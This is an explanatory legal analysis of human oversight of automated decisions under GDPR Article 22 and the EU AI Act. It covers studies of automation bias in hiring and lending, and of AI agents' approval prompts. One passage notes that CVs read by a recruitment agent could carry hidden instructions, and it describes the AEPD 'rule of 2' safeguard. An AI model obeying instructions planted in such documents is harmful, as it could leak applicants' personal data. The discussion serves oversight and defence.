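Article 99 of the Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach these duties. The GDPR's maximum for automated decisions is higher, at €20 million or 4%. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act's cap is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

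National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of such a company's average daily turnover to make it comply.

### Article 22 and Article 14 compared

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The controller (the bank) | The provider (the software company). The bank has related duties as deployer under Article 26 |
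| What triggers the duty | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Supplying a high-risk AI system, whoever makes the final decision |
| What is tested | Whether a person really influenced the decision and, if not, whether an exception and safeguards apply | Whether the design lets people oversee the system effectively |
| What the affected person can claim | Freedom from the decision unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the result | No individual remedy in Article 14 itself. Other articles provide for notice, an explanation and a complaint to an authority |
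| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Three other provisions of the AI Act give people information or a way to complain. Under Article 26(11), deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people when such a system is used to make or assist a decision about them. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervising authority. These provisions partly help customers whose bank uses a diligent reviewer, since the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of automated decisions may not cover them, but none entitles the customer to a new decision.

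Compliance with the AI Act cannot settle a case under Article 22 of the GDPR, because Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Proof of a working override button and a trained employee does not show what that employee did with a particular customer's application.

Laux and Ruschemeier reach the same conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice looked at the whole lending process and not only at who formally decided. They read the judgment as covering even reviewers with real power to decide, though the Court did not expressly go that far. Their conclusion does not depend on that reading, because a well-trained employee who never opens the files also fails the Working Party's test.

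One bank's careful review does not excuse a provider whose software makes oversight impossible, because the provider's other customers may have less careful staff. Sometimes only one of the two laws applies. Article 22 covered SCHUFA's scoring, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that it counts as an AI system under the Act. A high-risk system that controls an electricity grid needs human oversight under the Act, but Article 22 does not apply because the system makes no decisions about individuals.

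Evidence gathered for one law can still help under the other. In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European data protection authorities wrote that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for Article 22. If the bank logs what the system proposed and what the employee did, it has some of the proof that Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case.

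## Whether human reviewers catch automated errors

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both rest on the assumption that a person with enough knowledge, information and authority will notice when the software is wrong. Noticing errors is useful only if the reviewer also leaves sound recommendations alone. A bank employee who overturned every loan refusal would correct all the wrongful ones, but would also approve loans that the software had rightly refused.

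Earlier research gave some reason to doubt that human reviewers catch automated errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made predictions about criminal defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. If that were true everywhere, adding a reviewer would on average make decisions worse.

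### Reviewers who follow good and bad advice alike

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. To see what such review achieves, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. Participants came from an online panel, and few were likely to be professional recruiters.

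For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. Raters had previously judged the four qualified CVs to be about equally good. A participant who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, basing the moderate level of bias on tests of three real language models and making the strong level as extreme as possible. The table gives the results for well-paid occupations.

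| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured them |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups alike when they decided alone. When the software's recommendations were moderately biased, they copied the bias almost exactly. They followed the recommendations slightly less closely only when the software recommended one group exclusively. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the software strongly favoured the other candidates. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

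No single choice in the analyzed trials was clearly wrong, because the qualified candidates were equally good, and it is reasonable to follow a recommendation when choosing between equals. The discrimination is visible only across many choices. The study is therefore weaker evidence of whether people would notice a recommendation that was plainly bad for one applicant. Participants were not especially careful, though. They picked the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended, in 345 of the original 2,300 trials, and the researchers excluded those trials.

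In summer 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men and Germans.

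The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals still followed the generic model as readily as the fair one.

The professionals did not follow either the fair or the generic model very often. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This small influence was still enough to change the pattern of discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model professionals favoured men.

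Gaudeul and colleagues call participants' reluctance to follow the models' recommendations algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. But a profitable recommendation can still discriminate. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants discussed such conflicts, and they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

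The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one when it agreed with them. Its statistics support this only weakly, since participants' preferences affected their choices about equally with either model or with none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whom the paper cites, had called this kind of behaviour "selective adherence". In their Dutch experiments, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but civil servants tested soon after a childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern.

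The American participants followed the software far more closely than the European professionals did. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. The Americans saw equally good candidates and had little reason to disagree with the software, while the Europeans saw real differences between applicants, had just stated their own preferences and stood to gain from a good choice. Across the experiments, people's reliance on the advice did not depend much on whether it was good.

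A professional who compared both applicants and felt free to choose either would have a good claim to meaningful involvement under the Article 29 Working Party's test. Such involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, even though the generic model's discrimination would still have affected the applicants.

### Where people improved on the software

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that the company's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it before searching the database and contacting suitable people.

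The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men contacted. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. If recruiters contacted 8% of the women and 10% of the men, the ratio would be 0.8.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
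| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and also searched | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates taken from the software's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates found in the later search | 0.876 |

The recruiters chose a more balanced group than the software's list when they picked from it, and a still more balanced one when they went beyond it. They had far more freedom than a reviewer who can only confirm or override a decision. On average, they viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people for each vacancy. The company also hid names, photos and gender from them, so they had less opportunity to discriminate directly.

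Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. The software's own lists were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), so the type of job may explain part of the advantage of combining recruiters and software. Kaya and Bogers also do not know who was hired, and a balanced list can still contain unsuitable people. Kaya works for Jobindex.

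Letting people override software does not always improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who seemed to overrule a job test's results more often made worse hires on average. Managers may have trusted their impressions of people too much. The Jobindex recruiters could add candidates the software had missed, but that is a different skill from recognising which of its recommendations are wrong.

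Courts offer similar evidence of variation between people. *Man and machine* reports a study in which American judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but an override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. Another study in the review found that some judges did better than an algorithm. A bank that knew which of its employees could outperform its algorithm would have good reason to give them the difficult files.

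### How officials treated scores in Poland and the United States

A much-discussed example of nominal review in public administration is the program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), staff interviewed each person at a computer, the program gave every entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave access to very little help.

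Staff could change a profile, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software recorded every change and that the official was expected to type in a justification. Accepting the result required neither, which is the imbalance DLA Piper warned about. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to move anyone to another category.

In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. But GISWatch found that many treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Other officials used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some changed it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

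Those adjustments make override counts harder to interpret. If an official moved someone to a better profile as a favour, the override would look like independent review in the records. An official who disagreed with the program could also choose different answers during the interview, and the software might then produce the desired profile with no recorded override.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, identifies four influences on how staff oversaw it: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Much of the earlier research focused on the limits of individual attention. The Polish findings support Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism that the AI Act places the duty on automation bias on the software provider, who controls only the technology. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiling in 2018, and the government ended the profiling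 in 2019.

Officials may also pay attention to some scores and ignore others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An error that moves a family from a low to a mid-range score might therefore do little harm, while one that produces an extreme score could do much more. The average rate of agreement between staff and software would not show this difference.

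Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. Inspections of the same court in the first month and two years later could have reached opposite conclusions.

### Which measures reduce over-reliance

Software companies can choose from many techniques for supporting human review, but the evidence that they work is thin. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, lists explanations, systems that pass difficult cases to a person, and "frictional" designs, which deliberately slow the user down.

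The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested warnings and explanations together, and they failed. This weakens the case for using an on-screen notice to satisfy the AI Act's provision on automation bias. However, a single warning before 12 quick choices is a weak intervention, and longer training might do more.

Explanations have had mixed results elsewhere. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but note that the effect depends on the kind of explanation and that explanations help more with difficult tasks. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which includes agreement with correct recommendations. The EDPS's *TechDispatch* (2025) questions the general assumption that explainable AI improves oversight.

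An explanation shows how the software reached its result, but even a wrong result can have a clear explanation. As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out, an interface can also make unsupported reasons look authoritative. For the bank, the explanation "refused because of two missed payments" helps only if the employee can check whether the customer missed those payments.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly a person connects racial groups with high or low status. Companies use similar tests in workplace training. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often than the others did. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of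 the effect is uncertain.

The test may also have addressed the wrong problem. Participants followed the software whether it favoured white or non-white candidates, which suggests that their own stereotypes were not the main reason they followed it. Training on how the software goes wrong would be more relevant.

*Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants made predictions, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. People seem hard to persuade once they have committed to an answer. That protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice, so having reviewers decide before they see the software's output is most suitable where they are at least as competent as the software.

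The bank could have an employee decide on each application before seeing the score, then send any application where the two disagree to a second employee. Doing this for every application would be expensive enough to cancel much of the saving that led the bank to buy the software. But it would produce strong evidence under Article 22, because the log would contain a human decision that the software could not have influenced.

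*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on planted errors, which are cases known to be wrong, much as the Spanish agency AESIA does with its "forced error" mode. This should become more useful as software improves, because real errors become rarer and reviewers get less practice. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The case for planted errors still rests more on this reasoning than on measured improvements in detection.

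Laux and Ruschemeier cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Employees who answer for accuracy have a reason to check the file. Requiring them only to justify overrides, as in Poland, encourages them to agree with the system instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accordingly recommends that overriding the system should not harm employees' careers in workplaces that measure speed.

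Reviewers need feedback as well as accountability. The European professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Feedback is particularly hard for lenders to get, because they learn which approved customers fail to repay but not whether refused customers would have repaid. An employee who confirms a wrong refusal will almost never find out unless the bank has someone reassess a sample of those cases.

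Smaller caseloads would give reviewers more time per file, which regulators and reviewers both consider important, but the studies described here did not vary the time available. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit because it resembled real CV screening, and did not test a longer one. At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men rose from 0.687 among candidates whom recruiters merely saw in their own searches to 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention led to fairer choices. They also suspect busy periods, when the company tells recruiters to spend less time on each job, explain some of the monthly variation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows how much better a reviewer would do with half the files.

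### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws a harsher conclusion from the older research. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules make matters worse because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm harms someone, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame that official, who had little influence over the software or the workload.

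Corrêa (2025) argues in *Better together* that human oversight under the AI Act can help correct bias and errors, and that assigning the task to named individuals creates accountability. Green considers that assignment dangerous. Which of them is right depends on whether the individual could have prevented the harm. It is fair to hold an employee responsible for ignoring a payslip in the file, but not for missing a bias that can't be seen in any single file.

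The evidence since 2022 supports Green in part. The Joint Research Centre's professionals passed on a bias they had been warned about, and the American participants copied one they could hardly have seen. But the Jobindex recruiters and some judges improved on their software, so people can oversee algorithms at least sometimes.

His objection is stronger against Article 22 than against the AI Act, whose requirements on data and accuracy apply to high-risk systems whether or not the reviewer is diligent. Meaningful review removes the customer's right to contest the decision under Article 22. If the reviewer catches few errors, the customer has lost a legal protection and gained very little.

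Green himself proposes one reply, which is to test oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to show that using the algorithm is justified and that its reviewers can do what the policy expects, and the public or its representatives would then have a say. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a possible test for recruitment. It would compare people working alone, people who see a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to the evidence. It would also record how many errors they correct, how serious those errors are, and whether they defer to the software more for some groups than for others.

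Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors takes more data than a small deployer has. Suppose a bank wants to know whether training raises the share of planted errors its employees catch from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 93 planted errors for trained employees and another 93 for untrained ones. It would need more if only a few employees reviewed them, since one person's decisions tend to be alike. A bank with 300 refusals a quarter could not easily do this, but its software supplier could run the test with several customers.

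The other response is to oversee the whole system as well as individual cases. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that individual oversight is not enough. It recommends clear guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that organisations review overrides, because people can introduce discrimination that the software did not contain.

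Monitoring can reveal bias that a reviewer of individual cases would miss. Suppose the loan software refuses 30% of men and 36% of equally creditworthy women. An employee who handles 20 applications from each group would see about six refused men and seven refused women, and would have no reason to suspect bias. An analyst with 1,000 applications from each group would see about 300 and 360 refusals, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The bank could then have the software corrected, which overriding individual decisions would not do. It would still need the employee, because the analyst's totals could not show that one applicant's missed payments were recorded by mistake.

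## Which approvals of AI agent actions the two laws reach

An action that an AI agent needs approval for, such as opening a file or sending a message, is not necessarily a decision about a person. Someone can therefore approve everything an agent does without reviewing any decision that either law covers.

Whether the two laws reach an approval depends partly on who gives it and whom the action affects. An employee might approve an agent's action that affects someone else, such as rejecting a job applicant. A consumer might approve an agent's action on their own behalf, such as a purchase. A consumer's agent might also deal with a company whose software then makes a decision about that consumer.

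### What officials have said about agents

No court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether clicking an agent's approval prompt counts as meaningful human involvement. Officials have published some guidance on agents since 2025, none of it binding.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in September 2025 how the AI Act would apply to agents, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that the Commission's first answer raised questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems under the Act.

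The European Commission has since given a fuller answer in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover agents and does not treat them as a separate category. An agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it also has some kind of interface. The Commission calls its views preliminary and chose not to be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different things. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, describes agents as "fully covered", which is slightly stronger than the Commission's wording.

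*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), is the most detailed document on the data protection side. The AEPD explains that using an agent does not always lead to an automated decision under Article 22. For example, an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests makes no such decision. The AEPD deals separately with "other automated actions", such as sending an email, which can expose personal data even when nobody has decided anything about a person.

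The UK regulator, the ICO, has published a report on four possible futures for AI agents over the next two to five years. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the report is not formal guidance, but advises organisations to map where their agents may make significant automated decisions and to provide meaningful human review of those decisions. More specific British rules may follow, because the ICO is developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

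### One click for 380 rejections

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. Its AI agent reads them, selects 20 for interview and proposes to reject the other 380. A recruiter scrolls through the list for four minutes, or about 0.6 seconds per person, and approves all 380 rejections with one click.

The employer is the controller. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarises the AEPD's view that the organisation that deploys an agent and determines the purposes of the processing remains legally responsible, even if the agent carries out that processing.

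Each rejection is a decision, and Recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision with serious effects. The AEPD would ask whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact, or exclude people, and losing the chance of a job can do all three.

The remaining condition is that the decisions be solely automated. The recruiter had the power to stop the rejections and may be competent, but could not have considered 380 applications in four minutes. At two minutes each, reading them would have taken 12 hours and 40 minutes. Under the Article 29 Working Party's test, the recruiter's click was nominal review.

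The employer would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Working Party accepted automated shortlisting for an employer with tens of thousands of applicants, but one recruiter could read these 380 applications in under two working days.

Choosing a rule in advance is not the same as considering an applicant. Suppose the job requires a lorry licence, the recruiter told the agent to reject anyone without one, and 250 of the 380 had none. The employer might argue that the recruiter had already decided by setting that rule, and applying it does take little judgement. But the agent could misread a foreign licence, and nobody would notice. If setting the rule counted as human involvement, hardly any automated decision would fall under Article 22.

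A more careful recruiter might read a random sample of 40 of the 380 rejected applications, find no mistakes and approve the rest unread. This is sensible quality control, but it gives less assurance than it seems to. Even if 24 of the 380 rejections were wrong, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time. Nobody would have read the other 340 applications, so probably only the 40 sampled decisions would count as human.

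### Sixty prompts that never mention a rejection

Now suppose the agent asks the recruiter for permission much more often, 40 times to open files and 20 times to send interview invitations. The recruiter answers all 60 prompts, but none of them concerns a rejection. The agent marks the other 380 applicants as unsuccessful by itself.

The log would contain 60 human approvals instead of one, and the employer could present it as evidence of close supervision. But it would record no human involvement in the rejections. Permission to open a folder of CVs doesn't show who judged the applications in it.

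A recruiter who sees only the 20 names put forward for invitation has no basis for choosing them over the other 380. The employer could argue that approving the 20 invitations is also a decision not to invite the rest, which would be convincing if the recruiter had compared the two groups.

Those 60 prompts may still be useful for security. The AEPD recommends a "rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard for agents, adapted from a rule for web browsers. An agent should not process uncontrolled outside material, have access to sensitive information and act without human supervision all at the same time. A recruitment agent does the first two, because it reads CVs from 400 strangers, any of which could contain hidden instructions, and has access to everyone's personal data. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message removes the third element and could prevent a leak, but it gives the rejected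 applicants no protection under Article 22.

| | Recruiter's approvals | Recruiter's time | Rejections the recruiter saw | Rejections the recruiter weighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click for the whole list | 1 | 4 minutes | 380 | 0 |
| Prompts for files and invitations | 60 | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's shortlist of 20, which the recruiter reads closely | 5 | 2 hours | 15 | 15 |

The times in the last two rows are assumptions. In the last row, the recruiter invites five people from the shortlist and turns down the other 15 after reading their applications.

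### A shortlist before anyone looks

The recruiter in the last row does real work, so the employer might argue that the only decision was whom to invite, and that a person made it after two hours of careful reading.

The SCHUFA judgment makes this difficult, because the Court of Justice treated an earlier automated step as itself a decision when the next person "draws strongly" on it. For the 380 people outside the shortlist, the agent's ranking completely determined the outcome. They were worse off than OQ, whose lender had her application and could have approved it. But the agent had favoured the 15 people whom the recruiter turned down, so they can hardly claim that its ranking decided against them.

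If the employer gives the recruiter a button that opens the full list of 400 but the recruiter never uses it, the button should make little difference. OQ's lender and the Austrian advisers had the final say, and that did not rule out an automated decision.

Applying the judgment to an employer's own agent is still an argument by analogy, because the Court was concerned with three separate parties. The judgment fits more directly when a recruitment agency runs the agent and sends its client the names of 20 out of 400 applicants. The client cannot explain why the other 380 were rejected, since it may not know that they applied. The agency would be in much the same position as SCHUFA and would probably owe the applicants an explanation itself.

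The law is less clear about people who never applied for a job. An agent might search 10,000 online profiles and suggest 20 candidates, so 9,980 people miss a chance they did not know about. In most cases, being overlooked this way is probably too remote to resemble a legal effect, although it could be serious for someone whom every employer's agent overlooks. No authority appears to have decided this.

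### When a recruitment agent is high-risk

The AI Act covers this kind of search more clearly. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page include a tool that searches social media, job boards and CV databases for candidates. The Commission would class it as high-risk because it filters people and so affects who gets recruited.

The Commission would also class a ranking tool as high-risk if its rankings are a primary input, even when recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. In another example, software checks applicants' backgrounds and flags some as risky, and a busy employer may exclude them before anyone opens their files. The Commission comes close to describing nominal review when it observes that human review is "formally part of the process" there but the software heavily influences who advances.

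Several of a recruitment agent's tasks would be exempt from the high-risk category if separate programs performed them. The European Commission's examples include organising CVs in a searchable database, scheduling interviews and acknowledging applications. But the Commission would assess an agent's linked components as one system, so adding a step that ranks candidates to an agent that only schedules interviews could make the whole agent high-risk.

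Under the draft, a provider also can't claim the exemption by describing the ranking as preparation for the recruiter, because a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare it. An agent that predicts how well applicants would perform is profiling them, which also rules out the exemption.

All this depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Many agents are general office assistants. Under the Act's definitions on the European Commission's website, the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine the intended purpose. If these don't mention recruitment, the assistant may not be high-risk when the provider sells it.

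An employer who uses an AI agent to screen job applicants may take on the legal duties of the agent's provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, this happens to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The duties, which include designing for human oversight under Article 14, could be a heavy burden for a small company whose manager tells an agent to "reject the weakest 380" applicants.

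It is debatable whether typing an instruction changes a system's purpose. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for using a system in a way its provider did not intend, and a single careless instruction might count as that. Setting up the assistant to screen applicants for every vacancy looks much more like a new purpose. If it were not treated as one, an employer could avoid the high-risk rules by buying a general assistant instead of recruitment software.

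The AI Act's high-risk duties for recruitment do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Article 22 gives the 380 applicants more protection than the Act does. The Act's transparency rules already apply to an agent that writes to applicants. According to the European Commission, they have covered agents intended to interact with people since 2 August 2026. The provider must design such an agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious.

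### A consumer approves a purchase

Suppose a traveller's agent shows a €64 train ticket to Lyon, and the traveller clicks "allow" without checking the date. This may be an expensive mistake, but the traveller, unlike the recruiter, is deciding only for themselves.

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A traveller therefore has no duties as a controller when an agent handles names and addresses for a family holiday. But under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to whoever provides the means for such processing, so the company behind the agent must protect the data it handles.

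In Case C-101/01, the Court of Justice held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover a woman who had published information about colleagues on the internet, where anyone could read it. A user who lets an agent post a complaint naming a plumber could lose the exemption for the same reason. Article 22 would still rarely apply, because a complaint is not usually a decision about the plumber.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer has a similar exclusion, and Article 2(10), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use a system for a "purely" personal activity. The provider still has its own duties, but Annex III does not list shopping or booking travel, so the provider of an AI agent that books travel would not normally have to follow Article 14.

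In the European Commission's draft employment examples, a tool's classification can depend on whom it serves, even though the tools might use almost identical methods. Software that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk. Software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, or suggests changes to their CV, falls outside the recruitment category if only the job seeker sees the results. The Commission reasons that the job seeker starts and controls its use, outside the employer's recruitment process.

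A self-employed designer who has an agent buy office software would be a deployer under the AI Act, because the designer is acting professionally, but the purchase is not a high-risk use. Approving it would have few consequences under either law.

A private user's decision can matter greatly to someone else. Suppose a parent asks an agent to choose between 12 self-employed nannies and approves its choice without reading it. Recital 13 of the AI Act notes that using a system may affect people other than the deployer, but the parent would probably have no duties under the Act. An online platform that ranks nannies for its customers probably would, because the European Commission's draft examples treat ranking self-employed service providers as high-risk. The rejected nannies might have a claim against the platform under Article 22 of the GDPR. A claim against the parent would probably fail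 under the household exemption, unless a court decided that hiring a worker was too commercial to be purely personal.

### Could an agent's purchase be a decision about its user?

On a more literal reading, Article 22 might cover some purchases. If an agent cancels a user's home insurance and takes out another policy without asking, software alone has made a choice that changes the user's legal position. The company that runs the agent might be the controller, and the user is the data subject. This case appears to meet all three conditions.

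This reading is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the rule. The lawmakers wanted to protect people from powerful institutions that judge them by their records, whereas this user asked for help with their own affairs. The agent's company could also argue that its contract with the user makes the automated choice necessary, or that the user explicitly consented. But if the company earns a commission from one insurer and its agent steers users there, the user's need for protection seems closer to what the lawmakers had in mind.

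The AEPD explicitly excludes domestic use of agents from its guidance, but notes that such use may also have regulatory implications. No other authority seems to have addressed domestic use.

If the user had to approve the switch first, Article 22 would be an even less likely basis for a claim, because the user would have made the choice. It would be odd if users who approved it without paying attention could then say that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their own purchase. The tests for nominal review concern people who decide on behalf of a controller. A user who approves an unwanted policy would do better to rely on consumer law, such as a right to cancel, or on the contract with the agent's company.

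### When a company's software decides about the user

The third situation also starts with a click to approve an agent's action. A consumer asks an agent to find a loan, and the agent compares offers, fills in a form and displays the prompt "Submit this application?". The consumer reads everything carefully and clicks "allow", and the lender's software rejects the application two seconds later.

The consumer's click shows that the consumer wanted to apply, but not that anyone at the lender considered the application. The lender is the controller for the refusal, and only human involvement on the lender's side could take the refusal outside Article 22. The wording of Article 22(3), quoted in full in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), supports this by giving people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller". That paragraph is about review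 after the decision, but it would make little sense for the law to count the applicant as the lender's reviewer beforehand.

A consumer's acceptance can be confused with human review. Suppose a life insurer's software offers a consumer a policy for €48 a month, while most people of the same age pay €31. The agent displays the price, and the consumer accepts. The consumer has approved the result, but had no power to change the price and did not know how the insurer had calculated it. If nobody at the insurer weighed the consumer's case, the pricing was still solely automated.

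The price must still affect the consumer significantly. The Working Party's guidelines give the example of personalised prices so high that they effectively shut someone out of a service. An extra €17 a month may not shut most people out, but a refusal of cover might.

The agent may also have made a mistake in the form, such as entering the consumer's monthly income as their annual income. If accused of inventing the figure, the lender could fairly respond that the consumer approved the form, but that approval does not count as human involvement in the lender's decision. If the lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the consumer can contest the refusal and ask for a person to consider the correct figure.

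The AI Act covers the company's system even when the consumer uses their own agent privately. Credit scoring systems are high-risk, as are systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also lists systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits. As the deployer, the lender, insurer or authority is responsible for assigning people to oversee its system and cannot assign that task to the applicant.

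Ordinary purchases can belong here too. When the traveller approves the train ticket, the seller's software may reject the payment as suspicious. One failed booking would seldom be significant enough for Article 22, but a permanent ban from the only railway on the route could be. Fraud detection falls outside the Act's creditworthiness category, so Article 22 might apply to the ban even though the software is not high-risk.

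As consumers use more agents, companies may receive more applications and have more reason to automate their answers. techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* lists customer transactions among the tasks that agents can handle with little human oversight. One agent could then apply to another, and the applicant would be the only person involved.

### Can an approval click be explicit consent?

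A company that automates its answers might hope the approval click counts as explicit consent under Article 22, since a prompt seems like a good way to get a clear yes.

In the recruitment example, the recruiter's click does not count as consent because the recruiter cannot consent on behalf of 380 applicants. An employer could ask the applicants themselves, but would struggle to show that they agreed freely.

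The consumer who applies for a loan is the right person to consent to an automated decision on it, but clicking "allow" on "Submit this application?" only gives permission to send a form. The consumer may well expect an employee to read it. Likewise, the prompt "Buy this ticket for €64?" includes no information about how the seller will check the payment.

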